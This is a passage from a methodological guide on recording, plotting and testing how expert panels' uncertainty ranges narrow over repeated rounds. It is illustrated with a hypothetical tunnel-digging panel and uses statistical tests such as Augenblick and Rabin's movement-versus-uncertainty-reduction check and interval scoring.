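Seeing an old range makes it easier to explain a change, but it can also keep the new answer close to the old one. O'Hagan asked people on training courses to estimate the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. People gave higher probabilities for both when they saw the question about 8 million first. A range that people chose and defended themselves may influence them more than a number in a question. Hanea and colleagues report that experts using IDEA tend to stay close to their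 first answers unless they hear good reasons to change them. This is sensible when there is no new evidence, but it can also allow an early mistake to last.

Hiding the old range also has a drawback, because people do not give exactly the same answer twice. Suppose a member's midpoint varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 months each time they answer. Even without news, the average squared change between two rounds will be 9 + 9 = 18, so a typical change is about 4 months. A reader of the series could mistake this for a response to evidence. If six members vary independently, the average squared change in their mean midpoint is only 18 / 6 = 3, so the problem is smaller for a panel than for one expert.

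A reasonable compromise is to ask for a fresh private answer first, as the 2012 ice-sheet survey did, then show each member their previous range and let them revise their answer or explain the difference. Members may still remember their old figures, especially after a short gap. Welsh and Begg cite research showing that a person's repeated estimates are more independent the further apart they are made. Neither that research nor O'Hagan's experiment measured what happens when experts see their own range again months later.

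### How often to ask

Hanea and colleagues find no good evidence for any particular number of rounds, and they are discussing rounds within a single exercise, not over years. The tunnel panel has to decide how often to ask again based on its costs and how quickly it learns. Each new round gives members another chance to grow confident through familiarity alone, as may have happened to Slovic's handicappers. Long gaps leave the city with an outdated range and make it harder to tell which piece of evidence caused a change.

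Asking on fixed dates, such as every six months, prevents the organiser from asking only after dramatic news. The organiser can add a round after any result large enough to affect the city's plans. A scheduled round should go ahead even if the evidence log is empty, because a range that narrows before digging starts, when nobody has learned anything, is a clear warning of false certainty.

Later rounds can take less time than the first. In O'Hagan's workshop, the experts spent the morning on training, practice and a review of the evidence, and began the main estimate at 14:15. A few days later, they received a questionnaire about other scenarios. A panel could also meet for its first round and answer later ones by questionnaire, with a call to discuss any large differences. Starting with a questionnaire is riskier. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a remote procedure, it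 emailed detailed instructions, and the answers showed that experts had either not read them or not understood them.

### Asking in advance how much to narrow

Before the contractor drills, the organiser can ask each member what range they would state if the survey gave a particular result. Take the panel's first range of 20 to 60 months and a survey whose error has a standard deviation of 15.6 months. In the normal model, the correct answers are:

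| If the survey says | The new 80% range should be |
|---|---|
| 28 months | 20 to 48 |
| 40 months | 26 to 54 |
| 52 months | 32 to 60 |

Each range is 28 months wide, down from 40 before the survey. If a member gives answers like these but then gives a range of only 15 months after the drilling, the organiser can ask what else they learned. Without the earlier answers, the member could easily decide afterwards that the survey had been better than anyone expected.

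The answers can also reveal a contradiction before any data arrive. The survey should cut the variance of the panel's belief from 244 to 122. Since the average fall in variance equals the average squared change in the midpoint, the panel should expect its midpoint to move by about 11 months (the square root of 122) in either direction. A member who expects the range to narrow this much but can't imagine the midpoint moving more than two or three months is treating the survey as a way to confirm the current estimate.

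The organiser should include at least one surprising imagined result, such as 90 months, to see whether the member would widen the range. If the organiser asks only for a single future width, members may feel obliged to narrow their range even after a result that should have widened it.

This technique is the least tested part of the procedure. O'Hagan warns that people find it much harder to say what they would believe if something else were true than to estimate a single quantity. In 2019, he knew of essentially no research on which questions of this kind people understand best or answer most reliably. The figures given in advance may also anchor the member's estimate when the real result arrives. A panel should therefore start with three or four possible results. It should also ask about any mismatch between the advance and later estimates, since the member may have misjudged the survey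 in advance rather than overreacted to it afterwards.

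## What to record at each round and how to plot it

An organiser who asks members in advance how far a survey should narrow their ranges needs to record the answers to have them when the survey arrives. The members' reasons are just as important to record. The experts in O'Hagan's workshop lost theirs because they didn't write them down.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, wrote the *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) for people who estimate what public programmes will cost. In the guide's *Update the Program Cost Estimate with Actual Costs*, GAO advises documenting the reasons for all changes, so that others can see when, why and by how much a cost departed from the plan. According to GAO's *Survey of Step 12*, estimators who don't document how the old and new estimates compare cannot tell how well they are estimating.

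### The fields

The table shows a full record for one round of the tunnel panel, which has six members.

| Field | Entry for the third round |
|---|---|
| Date | Round opened 1 March 2027; each answer carries its own date |
| Exact question | Months from the machine's first day of boring to breakthrough, counting stoppages, if boring starts on 1 June 2028 |
| Confidence level | 80%, with other levels converted by the normal rule |
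| Each person's range and reasons | Member A: 32 to 50, best estimate 41, "three reports now agree about the rock"; the same for B to F |
| Pooled range | 31 to 51, from averaging the members' probabilities with equal weight |
| Who took part | A to F, all of whom also answered in the second round |
| Evidence log | Items 2 to 4 are new since the second round |

The exact question includes any figures that members saw with it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey in which 339 experts forecast the progress and effects of AI. One question was about the share of American working hours in which people would use generative AI in 2030. The experts saw a current figure of 2%, but a later version of its source implied about 4.1%. If the organisers asked again with the new figure, the forecasts might rise even if nothing in the world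 had changed. Readers can allow for this because the researchers reported which figure the experts saw.

One date for the whole round may be too coarse. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a later round of the same survey stayed open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result was 1.5 hours when the round opened. On 8 May, the testing organisation METR published a new result of just over 3 hours, close to the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for December. Only people who answered in the last few days could have known this.

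The organiser should add new entries and never overwrite old ones. Suppose the third tunnel report doesn't name its data, and the organiser learns in April that it used the same survey as the other two. The organiser should add a correction dated April and leave the March entry unchanged, because anyone who later judges the March range needs to know what the panel believed in March.

### The evidence log

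Each item in the log has a number, a date, a source, a judgement of its quality and a note of any earlier items that share its data.

| Item | Date | What the panel learned | Source | Quality | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 July 2026 | Contractor's brief predicts 40 months | Contractor's own test bores | Typical error about 16 months | None known |
| 2 | 5 November 2026 | Consultant's report predicts 41 months | Ground survey of October 2026 | Fair, but few bores | None known |
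| 3 | 30 November 2026 | Second report predicts 42 months | Same survey | As item 2 | Item 2 |
| 4 | 18 January 2027 | Third report predicts 43 months | Same survey | As item 2 | Items 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 14 June 2027 | Progress memo: permits and contracts are on schedule | City's project office | Reliable, but no ground data | Summarises items 1 to 4 |
| 6 | 12 January 2028 | A borehole finds a fault | Core samples from the drilling firm | Direct observation, at one spot | None |

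The source column needs a name and a date. Wynn, Grebici and Clarkson (2011), in *Modelling the evolution of uncertainty levels during design*, note that engineers may distrust a figure if they don't know who produced it or when, or if they think it is old enough to need updating. A number is the best entry for quality because the organiser can put it straight into the update formula. The overlap column supplies, at least roughly, the input to the formula for reports that share errors. Someone should fill it in when the report arrives, while the report's author can still say where the data came from.

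### Reasons for a change

Each member who changes a range picks one of six reasons.

| Reason | When it applies | Tunnel example |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The log has a new item that bears on the quantity | A borehole finds a fault |
| Reinterpretation | A member reads old evidence differently | A geologist rereads the first bores and sees signs of water |
| Changed question | The definition or the assumed conditions differ | The city now wants the time until trains can run |
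| Changed panel | Someone has joined, left or missed a round | The most pessimistic engineer retires |
| Corrected error | Someone finds a mistake in an earlier figure | A member had excluded stoppages |
| Time passed | The calendar has ruled out some values | After 30 months of digging, the total can't be 25 |

"Changed panel" can explain a change in the pooled range but not in any one member's range. "Time passed" is a doubtful reason before the digging starts, because nobody learns how fast the machine will bore by waiting. Members should choose the reason themselves. If the organiser disagrees, it is better to add a note than to change the reason, because the panel's own explanation is part of what a reader will want to check.

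Decisions are harder to classify. Wynn and colleagues distinguish two sources of doubt about a design: facts nobody knows precisely and things nobody has decided yet. The rock under the hill is the first kind, and the number of shifts the crew will work is the second. Suppose the panel expects 33 months if the crew works round the clock and 47 if it doesn't, and thinks the city is equally likely to choose either. The pending choice then contributes a standard deviation of 7 months, or 49 of the first round's variance of 244. When the city chooses, the variance falls to 195 and the 80% range narrows from 40 months to about 36, although nobody has learned anything about the ground.

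That narrowing is legitimate, and the log should list the decision as new evidence with the city as its source. If the city changes its mind, the range should widen again. If the question had specified round-the-clock work from the start, a switch to fewer shifts would count as a change to the question rather than new evidence.

### The five tunnel rounds

The panel meets every six months, with an extra round after the borehole.

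| Round | Date | 80% range | Midpoint | Width | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March 2026 | 20 to 60 | 40 | 40 | First estimate |
| 2 | 1 September 2026 | 26 to 54 | 40 | 28 | New evidence: item 1 |
| 3 | 1 March 2027 | 31 to 51 | 41 | 20 | New evidence: items 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 1 September 2027 | 34 to 46 | 40 | 12 | New evidence: item 5. Organiser's note: no ground data |
| 5 | 20 January 2028 | 48 to 80 | 64 | 32 | New evidence: item 6 |

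The log lets a reader see that the second round followed one independent source, the third followed three reports on a single survey, and the fourth followed a memo that contained nothing new about the rock. Without it, all three rounds would look like steady progress. The members who cited the memo may have been sincere, since a project that keeps to its timetable feels more predictable. Permits and contracts might affect the digging time a little, but a member who thinks so should write down how.

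### Plotting the rounds

The horizontal axis shows calendar time, to scale, and the vertical axis shows months of digging, from 0 to 90. Each round gets a vertical bar from its lower limit to its upper limit, with a dot at the midpoint, and a line joins the dots. The log's item numbers appear along the time axis at the dates the items arrived. A bracket joins items 2, 3 and 4 so that nobody counts them as three separate surveys. If the question changes, the line should break, because the bars before and after the change measure different things.

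On the tunnel's plot, the first four bars shrink around an almost level line. The fifth bar is entirely above the fourth, because its lower end is at 48 months and the fourth's upper end is at 46. In September 2027, the panel gave a 4% chance to anything above 48 months under the normal model, and four months later it gave 90%. The first bar, which reached 60 months, still overlaps the fifth.

The line through the midpoints matters as much as the bars, because a chart of widths alone would not show whether the estimate itself is rising or falling. GAO's *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* includes an invented example in which a programme's cost range narrows as its requirements become clearer, while the estimate rises.

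The organiser also has to label what the bars mean. Murphy and colleagues plot bands that show how far the experts' median forecasts differ from one another, and warn readers that these are not confidence intervals. If every member of the tunnel panel gave a median of 40 months, such a chart would show no band, however unsure each of them was. The tunnel's plot can show both the disagreement between members and each member's uncertainty by placing each member's range, as a thin grey bar, beside the pooled range.

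Some evidence suggests that seeing ranges plotted changes what people do. Dong (2012), in *Visualizing Uncertainty Information in Engineering Design Processes*, gave engineering designers a program that showed the range of possible scores for each option in one of their real projects, and compared it with a version that left the ranges out. Without the ranges, designers failed to tell when the options were too close to separate, even though they knew in general that much was uncertain. With the ranges, they recognised these cases better, became somewhat less confident in them and more often planned to look for the missing information. A second experiment, with teams, had similar results, and the teams that saw the ranges also talked more. These people were choosing between options at one moment, so the benefit of plotting one estimate over several years is still a guess, but the plot takes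 little effort to make.

### Why the organiser should keep every individual range

A pooled range can narrow although no member has become surer. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives the rule as a special case of a more general result. When a panel averages its members' probabilities with equal weight:

pooled variance = average of the members' variances + variance of their midpoints

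To see why, we can pick a member at random and then draw a digging time from that member's belief. The result is uncertain both because that member is unsure and because another member's belief would have a different midpoint.

Suppose each member's belief has a standard deviation of 8 months, and the members' midpoints have a standard deviation of 10. The pooled variance is 64 + 100 = 164, so the pooled standard deviation is 12.8 months. After a meeting, the standard deviation of the midpoints falls to 3, but each member is as unsure as before. The pooled variance is now 64 + 9 = 73, and the pooled standard deviation is 8.5 months. If the pooled belief is roughly normal, its 80% range has shrunk from about 33 months to 22, although the members learned nothing about the hill. A city that received only the pooled range could not tell whether it narrowed because of a good survey or because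 the members' midpoints moved closer together.

A departure can have the same effect. Suppose five members have midpoints of 38 months, the sixth has a midpoint of 62, and each member again has a standard deviation of 8. The variance of the midpoints is 80, which gives a pooled standard deviation of 12. If the sixth member leaves, the pooled standard deviation falls to 8, although nobody has changed their mind.

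The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem when it repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. It measured the change over nine months using only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times. On a scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Individual answers moved more than that rise suggests, as 15% of participants raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

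Disagreement between experts can account for much of a panel's total uncertainty. In the survey's first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty. At that split, a panel that came to agree completely would cut its pooled standard deviation by 30%, even if no member became more certain. The European Central Bank (ECB) already reports on both parts in its survey of professional forecasters. In late 2025, it attributed a fall in the forecasters' combined uncertainty about inflation two years ahead to less disagreement and less uncertainty in individual forecasts.

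Economists dispute whether the pooled range should include disagreement at all. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, in *Measuring Uncertainty of A Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that it should, because a policymaker with several forecasts faces the uncertainty of a typical forecaster picked at random. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, argue for leaving it out when the individual ranges are about right. Their argument starts from an identity that holds whatever the outcome:

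average squared error of the members' midpoints = squared error of the pooled midpoint + variance of the midpoints

Disagreement therefore makes the pooled midpoint better than the typical member's. If the members' variances of 64 after the panel's meeting are correct on average, the pooled midpoint should have an expected squared error of 64 − 9 = 55. The pooled variance is 73, which is too large by 18, or twice the disagreement of 9. Leaving disagreement out of the pooled variance gave better forecasts in Knüppel and Krüger's simulations and in a test on inflation.

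Knüppel and Krüger add that the extra width can help if individual ranges are too narrow, and experts' ranges often are. If the members' actual errors had a variance of 100 instead of 64, the expected squared error of the pooled midpoint would be 91, and even the wider pooled range would be too narrow. For a panel with no proven record of calibration, it seems safer to keep disagreement in the pooled range and report its two parts separately.

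The organiser can also use the identity to check the members' ranges years before the tunnel is finished. Before the meeting, the variance of the midpoints was 100, so the members' average squared error must be at least 100 however long the digging takes. Their own ranges implied 64. In one round, that could be bad luck. If it keeps happening across different questions, the members are stating their ranges too narrowly.

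### Wing design and software

Wing designers at a major aircraft manufacturer passed one another provisional loads as ranges of about ±15% at the start of one design phase, according to interviews that Wynn and colleagues drew on. The researchers propose tracking five things for each piece of design information: the width of its range, whether documents contradict one another, how far a prediction is likely to be from the real value, how many options are still open, and how likely the information is to change.

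They used these levels in a computer model of the design process. In one simulation, the wing's designers made fast early progress but faced long delays later if they took on new objectives too quickly, and wasted effort if they took them on too slowly. The researchers built the models to illustrate the method, not to give accurate results, and they left using uncertainty levels to monitor a real project for future work. The tunnel panel could still borrow the last of the five levels to mark log items that are likely to change, such as a route the city has not yet approved.

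Software teams have a method that relies less on opinion. In *Reducing Estimation Uncertainty with Continuous Assessment*, Aroonvatanaporn, Sinthop and Boehm (2010) write that teams estimate the effort a project will take but do little to correct the figure afterward. Boehm's 1981 ranges became software's cone of uncertainty. In the paper's method, a program counts the code written so far, the team compares this progress with the effort spent, and a standard cost model predicts the remaining effort. The team then adjusts the model's settings and repeats the process throughout the project. The researchers expect estimated and actual effort to converge eventually, but the two have to meet by the end of any project, so convergence alone would not prove that the method works.

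The tunnel panel could do the same once the machine is running. Suppose the tunnel is 4,800 metres long and the machine bores 960 metres in its first 12 months. At 80 metres a month, the remaining 3,840 metres will take 48 months, for a total of 60. If harder rock slows the machine to 60 metres a month, they will take 64 months, for a total of 76. The measured rate is reliable and easy to record, but the panel still has to judge how similar the remaining ground is to the ground already bored.

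### A full record and a light one

Keeping a full record takes time. Murphy and colleagues' experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which covered several questions, and their written reasons averaged 92 words. At that pace, six tunnel engineers would together spend more than four hours on each round. *COTIPMO* (2012), a later framework for tracking software projects, describes such assessments as often complex and discouraging, and uses software to make them quicker. A small team without special software can shorten the record instead.

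| | Full record | Light record |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording and all figures shown | The same |
| Individual answers | Limits, best estimate, confidence and a paragraph of reasons | Limits, best estimate, confidence and one sentence |
| Pooled range | Calculated every round, with both parts of its variance | Calculated when someone needs it |
| Evidence log | Source, date, quality, overlap and likelihood of change | Source, date and whose data it uses |
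| Reason for change | One from each member | One for the panel |
| Plot | Individual and pooled bars, with log items | Pooled bars, with log items |

Most of what the light record leaves out can be reconstructed later. Anyone can calculate the pooled range in a few minutes from the individual ranges, which the log needs to include because they can't be recovered from the pooled range. An engineer can reassess the quality of an old survey from its report, if the log identifies the report. Full reasons are the exception, because members asked for them two years later will answer with hindsight. A team with little time could therefore use the light record for most rounds and ask for full reasons, before the meeting ends, whenever the range has changed by more than about a quarter.

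## How to test whether the narrowing was justified

A reader can find signs of false certainty in the tunnel panel's record years before the digging ends. People who learn something should change their estimates as well as narrow their ranges, so the reader can compare how far the estimates moved with how much the ranges narrowed. Once the panel knows some true values, it can also count how many fell within its ranges and score those ranges.

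### Why movement should match uncertainty reduction

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that the squared changes in an estimate (movement) add up, on average, to the fall in its variance (uncertainty reduction). This holds for anyone who starts from accurate beliefs and updates them correctly, whatever kind of news arrives.

In their example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and states the chance that both will be heads. A probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 at the start and zero after the second toss. The movement depends on how the coin lands.

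| Tosses | Stated chance of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty reduction.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If the stated chance changes from *p* to *q*, movement minus uncertainty reduction is:

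(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

Before the news arrives, the possible values of *q* must average *p*, because an expert who expects to raise an estimate after the news already has a reason to raise it now. So *p* − *q* averages zero. The right-hand side also averages zero, because the news cannot change 2*p* − 1.

The same holds for an estimate in months. Write *m* for the estimate before the news, *m*′ for the estimate after it and *X* for the true value. Then

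*X* − *m* = (*X* − *m*′) + (*m*′ − *m*).

Squaring both sides gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product averages zero, because errors around a correct new estimate average zero whatever that estimate is. This leaves:

variance before the news = average variance after it + average squared change in the estimate.

The estimate here is the mean of the belief, which is the midpoint if the range is symmetric. The test also needs the ranges because, as Augenblick and Rabin show, correct updating could produce any series of best estimates if the person began unsure enough. A swing from 30 to 50 months is alarming from a panel that had stated a range of 28 to 32, but not from one that had stated 5 to 100.

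### The tunnel's five rounds

The table applies the test to the tunnel record, using the normal model to turn each range into a variance.

| Rounds | Fall in variance | Squared change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 124 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 58 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | 39 | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | −134 | 576 |

Over the first four rounds, the variance fell by about 222, but the movement was only 2. A panel that had learned enough to narrow its range from 40 months to 12 would typically have shifted its midpoint by about 15 months (the square root of 222). In the normal model, the chance of a movement of 2 or less is about 1 in 700.

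The borehole then shifted the midpoint by 24 months. That is 5.1 of the panel's fourth-round standard deviations, and under a normal model a gap that large should occur about three times in ten million. Real measurements produce such gaps far more often, so the exact odds mean little. But the new midpoint is only 1.5 standard deviations from the first round's, and a gap of that size should occur about one time in eight. The new midpoint was just outside the first range, and the later narrowing put it far outside.

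Adding up all five rounds would hide the problem. Total movement is 578 and the variance fell by only 88, so the panel seems to have changed its mind too much. Augenblick and Rabin describe a similar reversal in people who read new evidence as support for what they already believe. Their beliefs move too little at first, then a long way when the truth comes out. The options prices that Augenblick and colleagues studied also moved too much over a contract's whole life, which hid the opposite pattern near the end. The organiser should therefore compare movement with narrowing in separate stages, such as before and after digging starts, and should choose the stages in advance, because anyone who searches a long series will find a calm stretch somewhere.

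### Why one calm series proves little

The figure of 1 in 700 depends on the normal model, in which news consists of many ordinary surprises. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without an assumption of this kind, a single series could be correct however little it moves. In their example, a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe, and with 50 days left, the chance of avoiding one is 50%. If no gaffe happens, a correct observer's stated chance of a win rises from 50% to 100% in 50 small steps. The movement is about 0.005, while the variance falls by 0.25. This happens half the time. In the other half, a gaffe causes a large movement by sending the chance to zero.

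A tunnel panel could be in the same position. Suppose it expects digging to take 38 months if the rock is sound and 58 if there is a fault, and gives a fault a 10% chance. Its estimate is 40 months and its variance is 36. If drilling rules out the fault, the variance falls by 36 and the estimate by 2 months, so the movement is 4. If drilling finds the fault, the estimate rises by 18 months, so the movement is 324. The average movement is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 324 = 36, which matches the initial variance as it should, but nine times out of ten the panel will rightly narrow its range with little movement. The evidence log can help separate the two cases because it shows whether anyone did drilling that could have found a fault. Nobody had done so before the panel's fourth round.

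Testing a panel properly requires many quantities. In the normal model, if each of ten independent quantities is revised once, total movement will fall below 39% of its expected value about one time in twenty. With 30 quantities, that cutoff rises to 62%, so smaller shortfalls become detectable. To combine quantities measured in different units, such as months, metres and money, the organiser can divide each quantity's movement and uncertainty reduction by its first-round variance.

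Augenblick and Rabin also give limits that hold for any kind of news, but these are very loose. For 200 questions that start at 50% and end with a known answer, total movement should average 50 and will lie between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. For 20 questions, there is no lower limit. Most analysts would do better with Augenblick and Rabin's main method, an ordinary statistical test of whether movement minus uncertainty reduction averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this test only when the total movement in a set of probabilities is at least 3.

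Passing the test does not prove that a panel updates well. Someone who never reads a report can pass, because their beliefs match those of a careful person who never received it. Someone who updates correctly on evidence about the wrong hillside can also pass, at least until the true value is known. A panel that updates well can fail if its starting belief was wrong. The test still works if the panel meets only every six months, because the equality holds between any two dates.

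People's answers vary even without news, and this noise adds movement to a series. On average, it makes the series look less calm than it is, so it can hide one that is too calm. The effect of rounding is less predictable. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding probabilities to the nearest 5% changed the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction by between −1% and +5%, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it by 9% in one case.

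### Studies that found too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to the forecasting tournament, using 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 people gave for 291 events. Movement was 20% greater than uncertainty reduction. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. Random reporting errors could explain the excess only if they had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50%, which seems too large.

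These were largely the same forecasts whose average confidence closely matched their accuracy. Both results can hold because a person who remembers only the latest piece of news, and judges it correctly, will be right 70% of the time when they say 70%. But their forecasts will swing back and forth without settling, and the movement test will detect this.

Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a far larger excess in a national survey that asked Americans to spread probability over six wage brackets for the best job offer they might receive in the next four months. Among 2,456 people who answered at least twice, movement was 518% of uncertainty reduction. Careless answers alone could explain this only if people had misstated their first beliefs by a total of 116 percentage points across the six brackets.

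That figure needs some caution. Each survey asked about a new four-month period, so the test is valid only if the offers a person could expect stayed the same. Brown and Chan found no sign that average offers had changed, but they could not check this for each person. The brackets also changed between surveys, so Brown and Chan had to estimate how the later answers would fit the earlier brackets. Most participants were not looking for a job and may not have thought hard about the question.

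Both studies found people changing their minds more than their growing certainty justified, whereas the tunnel panel grew certain without changing its mind. According to Augenblick and Rabin, people's estimates move too much when they overreact to news or forget what they knew before, and too little when they underreact or lean too heavily on their existing view. Of these four faults, only leaning too heavily on an existing view combines too little movement with too much certainty in the long run, so it is the one to suspect in the tunnel panel. The only clear case of too little movement in their data was a baseball website's computer program, whose estimates of each team's chance of winning moved about 7% less than they should have.

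Even so, an estimate whose range starts too narrow can later show excess movement. Brown and Chan found that in 22% to 37% of the changes they studied, depending on the cutoff, a wage bracket went from having no stated chance to being likely. The tunnel panel made a similar jump in the fifth round, when a result it had almost ruled out became its best estimate.

### Three simpler checks

The organiser can also compare how much the range narrowed in each round with how much narrowing the evidence log supports. For example, the organiser could assume that the October 2026 ground survey was as accurate as the contractor's, and count it only once even though three reports described it.

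| Round | New evidence about the ground | Stated width | Width the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First estimate | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | One survey | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | One survey, reported three times | 20 | 23 |
| 4 | None | 12 | 23 |

The third range is slightly too narrow, and the fourth is about half as wide as it should be. Running the update formula backwards leads to the same conclusion. To narrow its range from 20 months to 12, the panel needed a new, independent survey with a typical error of about 6 months, but the contractor's error was about 16 months. This check works for a single quantity, but it depends on someone having judged each survey's quality fairly.

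Another check is whether later midpoints fall inside earlier ranges. They should do so more often than the true value does, because a new midpoint usually moves only part of the way to the truth. If a panel correctly halves the width of an 80% range, the new midpoint should fall outside the old range only about 14% of the time. The probability of this happening by chance for at least five of ten unrelated quantities is below 1%, so if it does happen, the earlier ranges were probably too narrow. The tunnel's fifth midpoint, 64 months, lies outside all four earlier ranges, missing the first by 4 months and the fourth by 18.

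A range can widen and still pass this check. *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts* (Tankov and Tinsi, 2021) shows successive forecasts of a French wind plant's output at a fixed time, and the range sometimes widened as that time approached. However, the estimate in a correct forecast cannot drift in a predictable direction.

The third check is to look for such a drift. If a panel raises its estimate from 40 months to 43, then 46, then 49, it could have saved time by moving further at the start. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tested whether revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices were related to earlier revisions. They should have been unrelated, but the correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests, so upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions. This suggests that forecasters adjust to news too slowly. A pooled estimate can also drift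 because members hear the same news at different times, so it helps to check individual answers too.

The tunnel panel's revisions were 0, +1, −1 and +24 months, too few to show a pattern. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) found that pooling the revisions for several events makes the check more powerful when each series is short. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest that the check is still weaker than the movement test for the faults they studied. With 30 series from people who gave too much weight to their existing view, the movement test detected the fault 76% of the time, and a check on successive revisions detected it 43% of the time. The check on revisions may do better when people overreact and then quickly correct themselves.

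### Counting hits in each round

None of these checks shows whether the ranges contain the truth. The panel can learn that only from known answers, and it can get some sooner by adding questions that will soon be settled, such as how many metres the machine will bore next month or what the next contract will cost. Skill at these questions may not carry over fully to the tunnel, but some evidence suggests that calibration carries over between subjects. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey) found that executives whose ranges for the stock market were too narrow were similarly miscalibrated in forecasts about their own firms.

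The organiser should calculate the hit rate separately for each round. A falling rate shows that the panel's confidence grew faster than its knowledge, while a low but steady rate shows only that the ranges were too narrow from the start.

Suppose an expert gave 80% ranges for ten quantities whose answers are now known. The first-round ranges contained eight of the answers and the fourth-round ranges contained five. Well-calibrated 80% ranges would contain five or fewer of the ten answers only about 3% of the time, so the fourth-round ranges are probably too narrow. The evidence that the ranges became less accurate between the two rounds is weaker. If three answers fell outside their ranges after the narrowing and none moved inside, the difference rests on three cases. If moves in either direction were equally likely, all three would be outward one time in eight.

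These odds assume that the quantities are unrelated. If all ten concern the same hill, one hidden fault could put most of them outside their ranges. The tunnel's five ranges also don't count as five tests, because they all estimate the same digging time.

### Scoring a range against the answer

A hit rate treats a range that misses by a week the same as one that misses by a year, and a panel could reach 100% by stating absurdly wide ranges. The *interval score* takes both width and distance into account. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the formula, which for an 80% range becomes:

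score = width + 10 × distance by which the true value falls outside the range.

A lower score is better. The table shows how the tunnel panel's ranges would score for two possible digging times.

| Round | 80% range | Score if the digging takes 42 months | Score if it takes 64 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 26 to 54 | 28 | 128 |
| 3 | 31 to 51 | 20 | 150 |
| 4 | 34 to 46 | 12 | 192 |
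| 5 | 48 to 80 | 92 | 32 |

The fourth range scores better than the first if the digging takes between about 31 and 49 months. A panel that narrowed its range for no good reason can therefore score better on a single outcome, so only the average score over many quantities can show whether the narrowing was justified.

With a multiplier of 10, the panel gets its best expected score (lower is better) by stating the 80% range it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score with this property *proper*. Raising the upper limit by a month adds one point for certain and removes ten if the digging runs past it. Raising it is therefore worthwhile until the chance of running past it falls to 10%, which is the correct upper end of an 80% range. If the panel's errors have a standard deviation of 15.6 months, the correct 80% range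 scores 55 on average and a range half as wide scores 69.

Cooke objects that the interval score lets a narrow range make up for overconfidence. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A correct 90% range, from 5 to 95, has an average score of 95. An expert who names the single value 50, and claims a 40% chance of being exactly right, gets a better average score of 83. As Cooke acknowledges, this works only when the scores compared are for different confidence levels. If the expert had claimed 90% for that single value, the average score would have been 500. The organiser should therefore score only ranges stated at the same level, and report the hit rate beside the score.

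Cooke's own *statistical accuracy score* ignores width. It measures how well the answers fit the probabilities that the expert stated. Experts usually give five values for each quantity, which divide the possible answers into six bands. The tunnel panel's 80% range gives three bands, with 10% below, 80% inside and 10% above. If *N* is the number of quantities, *p* is the stated probability of a band and *s* is the share of answers that landed in it, the calculation starts from:

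2*N* × the sum over all bands of *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

This is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly. A standard chi-square table converts it into the score, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. A higher score is better.

Unlike the hit rate, the accuracy score depends on which side of the ranges the misses fall. A panel with five hits on ten quantities scores about 0.10 if two answers fall below its ranges and three above, but only 0.003 if all five fall above. Such lopsided misses mean that the ranges are too narrow and their midpoints are also biased, as in the Norwegian oil forecasts.

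Experts often do poorly on this score. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected the results of 516 experts in 49 studies, and only 133 scored above 0.05, the usual threshold. The best expert in a study typically scored at least 10,000 times as high as the worst. These gaps are less precise than they sound, because many of the studies used only about ten questions, which Cooke warns reveal only gross differences. But when Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels did not reproduce the differences found in the real ones. Some experts are better calibrated than others, which is another reason to keep individual records.

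### Correcting the width

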